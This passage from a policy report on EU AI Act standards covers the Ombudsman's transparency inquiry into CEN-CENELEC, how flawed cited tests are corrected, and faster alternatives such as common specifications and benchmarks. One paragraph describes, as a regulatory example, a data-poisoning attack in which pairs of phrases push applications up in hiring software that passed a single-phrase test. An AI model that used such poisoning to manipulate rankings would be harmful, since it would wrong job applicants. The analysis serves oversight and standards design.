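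### The Ombudsman's inquiry

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory took these concerns to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, meeting minutes and working documents. It also wanted consultants to name their clients.

Its legal argument relied on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that harmonised standards are part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards. The campaigners concluded that the process behind the standards should be open as well.

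In its reply, the European Commission accepted that it must disclose standards once they are part of EU law. By this reasoning, people should be able to obtain EN 18286 through the Commission now that the Official Journal cites it. But the Commission argued that the judgment does not extend to drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect before citation. It added that releasing them would harm CEN-CENELEC's commercial interests. In any case, it had no list of the experts' employers. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

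The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, replied in April 2026 that the court had not ruled on agendas, minutes or lists of participants, so the question was still open.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision issued on 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Anjinho found no maladministration. The Commission had taken concrete steps to hold the standards bodies accountable, and it reviewed the substance of standards before approving them. Anjinho supported the campaigners' aim of greater transparency and encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the bodies more open, but did not order anything to be published.

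The campaigners and the Commission disagree partly about how strict the rules should be. The campaigners proposed rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The Commission objected that this would exclude every company that sells AI systems. That would be a serious loss, but publishing affiliations would not require it, because an expert could disclose an employer or client and still take part.

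Minutes would be especially useful for standards on unsettled subjects. If a finished standard includes a threshold without explaining it, readers cannot tell whether it came from an experiment, a judgement about acceptable harm or a compromise between two companies. A later committee also needs to know this to decide whether new research is a reason to change the threshold. CEN and CENELEC could meet much of this need by publishing a short justification with each important requirement, without revealing who said what.

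### When a cited test proves unsound

CEN and CENELEC normally review a European standard within five years, and they can correct or amend it earlier. That review schedule is adequate for a text on company procedures but much too slow for one that depends on known methods of attack.

The Commission cites a particular edition of a standard, so even after a better edition is published, the old one keeps its legal effect until the Commission replaces or withdraws the citation. If the flawed test is in a separate document, and the standard makes a dated reference to it, the committee has to correct that document and then update the reference.

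Suppose a cited standard contained the poisoning test described earlier, in which hiring software passes if no single phrase moves an application up by more than ten places. A researcher then shows that products which passed are vulnerable to attackers who use pairs of phrases. The suppliers still benefit from the presumption of conformity. An authority can rebut that presumption for a particular product, and the researcher's results would help, but the authority has to make a separate case against each supplier. The suppliers still have to manage risks that come to light after sale, so they cannot ignore the discovery just because their products passed the test.

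A member state or the European Parliament can make a formal objection to the standard itself, but the researcher cannot and would have to persuade one of them to do so. The European Commission says it can then keep, restrict or withdraw the standard's citation. A restriction would suit this case because it could remove the presumption of conformity for poisoning and leave the rest of the standard untouched.

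However, even a narrow restriction could have large consequences. Manufacturers that avoid outside assessment by applying standards for all the high-risk requirements could lose that option until a replacement standard arrived, even if their products resist the new attack. This would give manufacturers a reason to oppose the restriction and the Commission a reason to hesitate. The replacement would have to be written, and would then take about a year to move from enquiry to citation if it went as quickly as EN 18286 did.

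Drafters can reduce the problem by writing tests that do not depend on a fixed list of attacks. For example, a standard could require testers to consider every relevant attack published up to three months before the test and to explain any they leave out. The requirement would stay the same while the attacks changed, though laboratories might disagree about which attacks are relevant.

### Faster alternatives

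Some of this material does not have to be in a harmonised standard. The alternatives are usually faster, but most have less legal effect.

| Instrument | Speed | Legal effect | Openness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonised standard | About 41 months for the first | Presumption of conformity once cited | Confidential drafting, then a public enquiry |
| Common specifications | Depends on the Commission | Presumption of conformity | Final text free to read |
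| Commission guidelines | Usually months | No presumption | Final text free to read |
| Technical specification from CEN or CENELEC | Faster, as it needs no public enquiry | No presumption | Confidential drafting, text usually for sale |
| Public benchmark | Can change within days | None by itself | Open to everyone, including developers who tune their models to it |

The price of standards limits openness even when the process is public. The German edition of CEN's draft EN 18286 cost at least €149.80 during the comment period.

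Common specifications are the only alternative with the same legal effect as a harmonised standard. The European Commission can adopt them when standards are late or inadequate, provided it does not expect a suitable standard within a reasonable time. In February 2026 it was not planning any, but said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Common specifications could end a deadlock between companies or countries, because the Commission would not need the committee's consensus. But officials would still have to choose a robustness threshold using the same incomplete research that JTC 21 has, probably with fewer specialists to help them.

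Guidelines are better suited to disputes about what the Act means. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it might use them to fill gaps left by late standards, and the 2026 amendment requires several sets of them. The Commission must explain by 1 August 2027 how makers of regulated products can combine the Act's risk management with their existing systems, and publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on monitoring systems after sale. Providers of Annex III systems will have only three months to use the monitoring guidance before their rules apply.

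A technical specification is often the best first step for unsettled test methods. CEN and CENELEC use this format for subjects that are still developing, and they review the text within three years instead of five. Providers could try a method for attacking a model, report where the method fails and help improve it before it carries a presumption of conformity. A public benchmark can change even faster, though its maintainers would need to keep some tests secret so developers cannot prepare for them.

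The 2026 amendment allows this approach, because the documents it requires on joint compliance with the AI Act and other product laws need not all be harmonised standards. For robustness, JTC 21 could similarly put confidence levels and rules for independent test data in the harmonised standard, and the newest attack methods in a technical specification. A supplier that used those methods would get no extra presumption of conformity, but it would have better evidence if an authority questioned its product.
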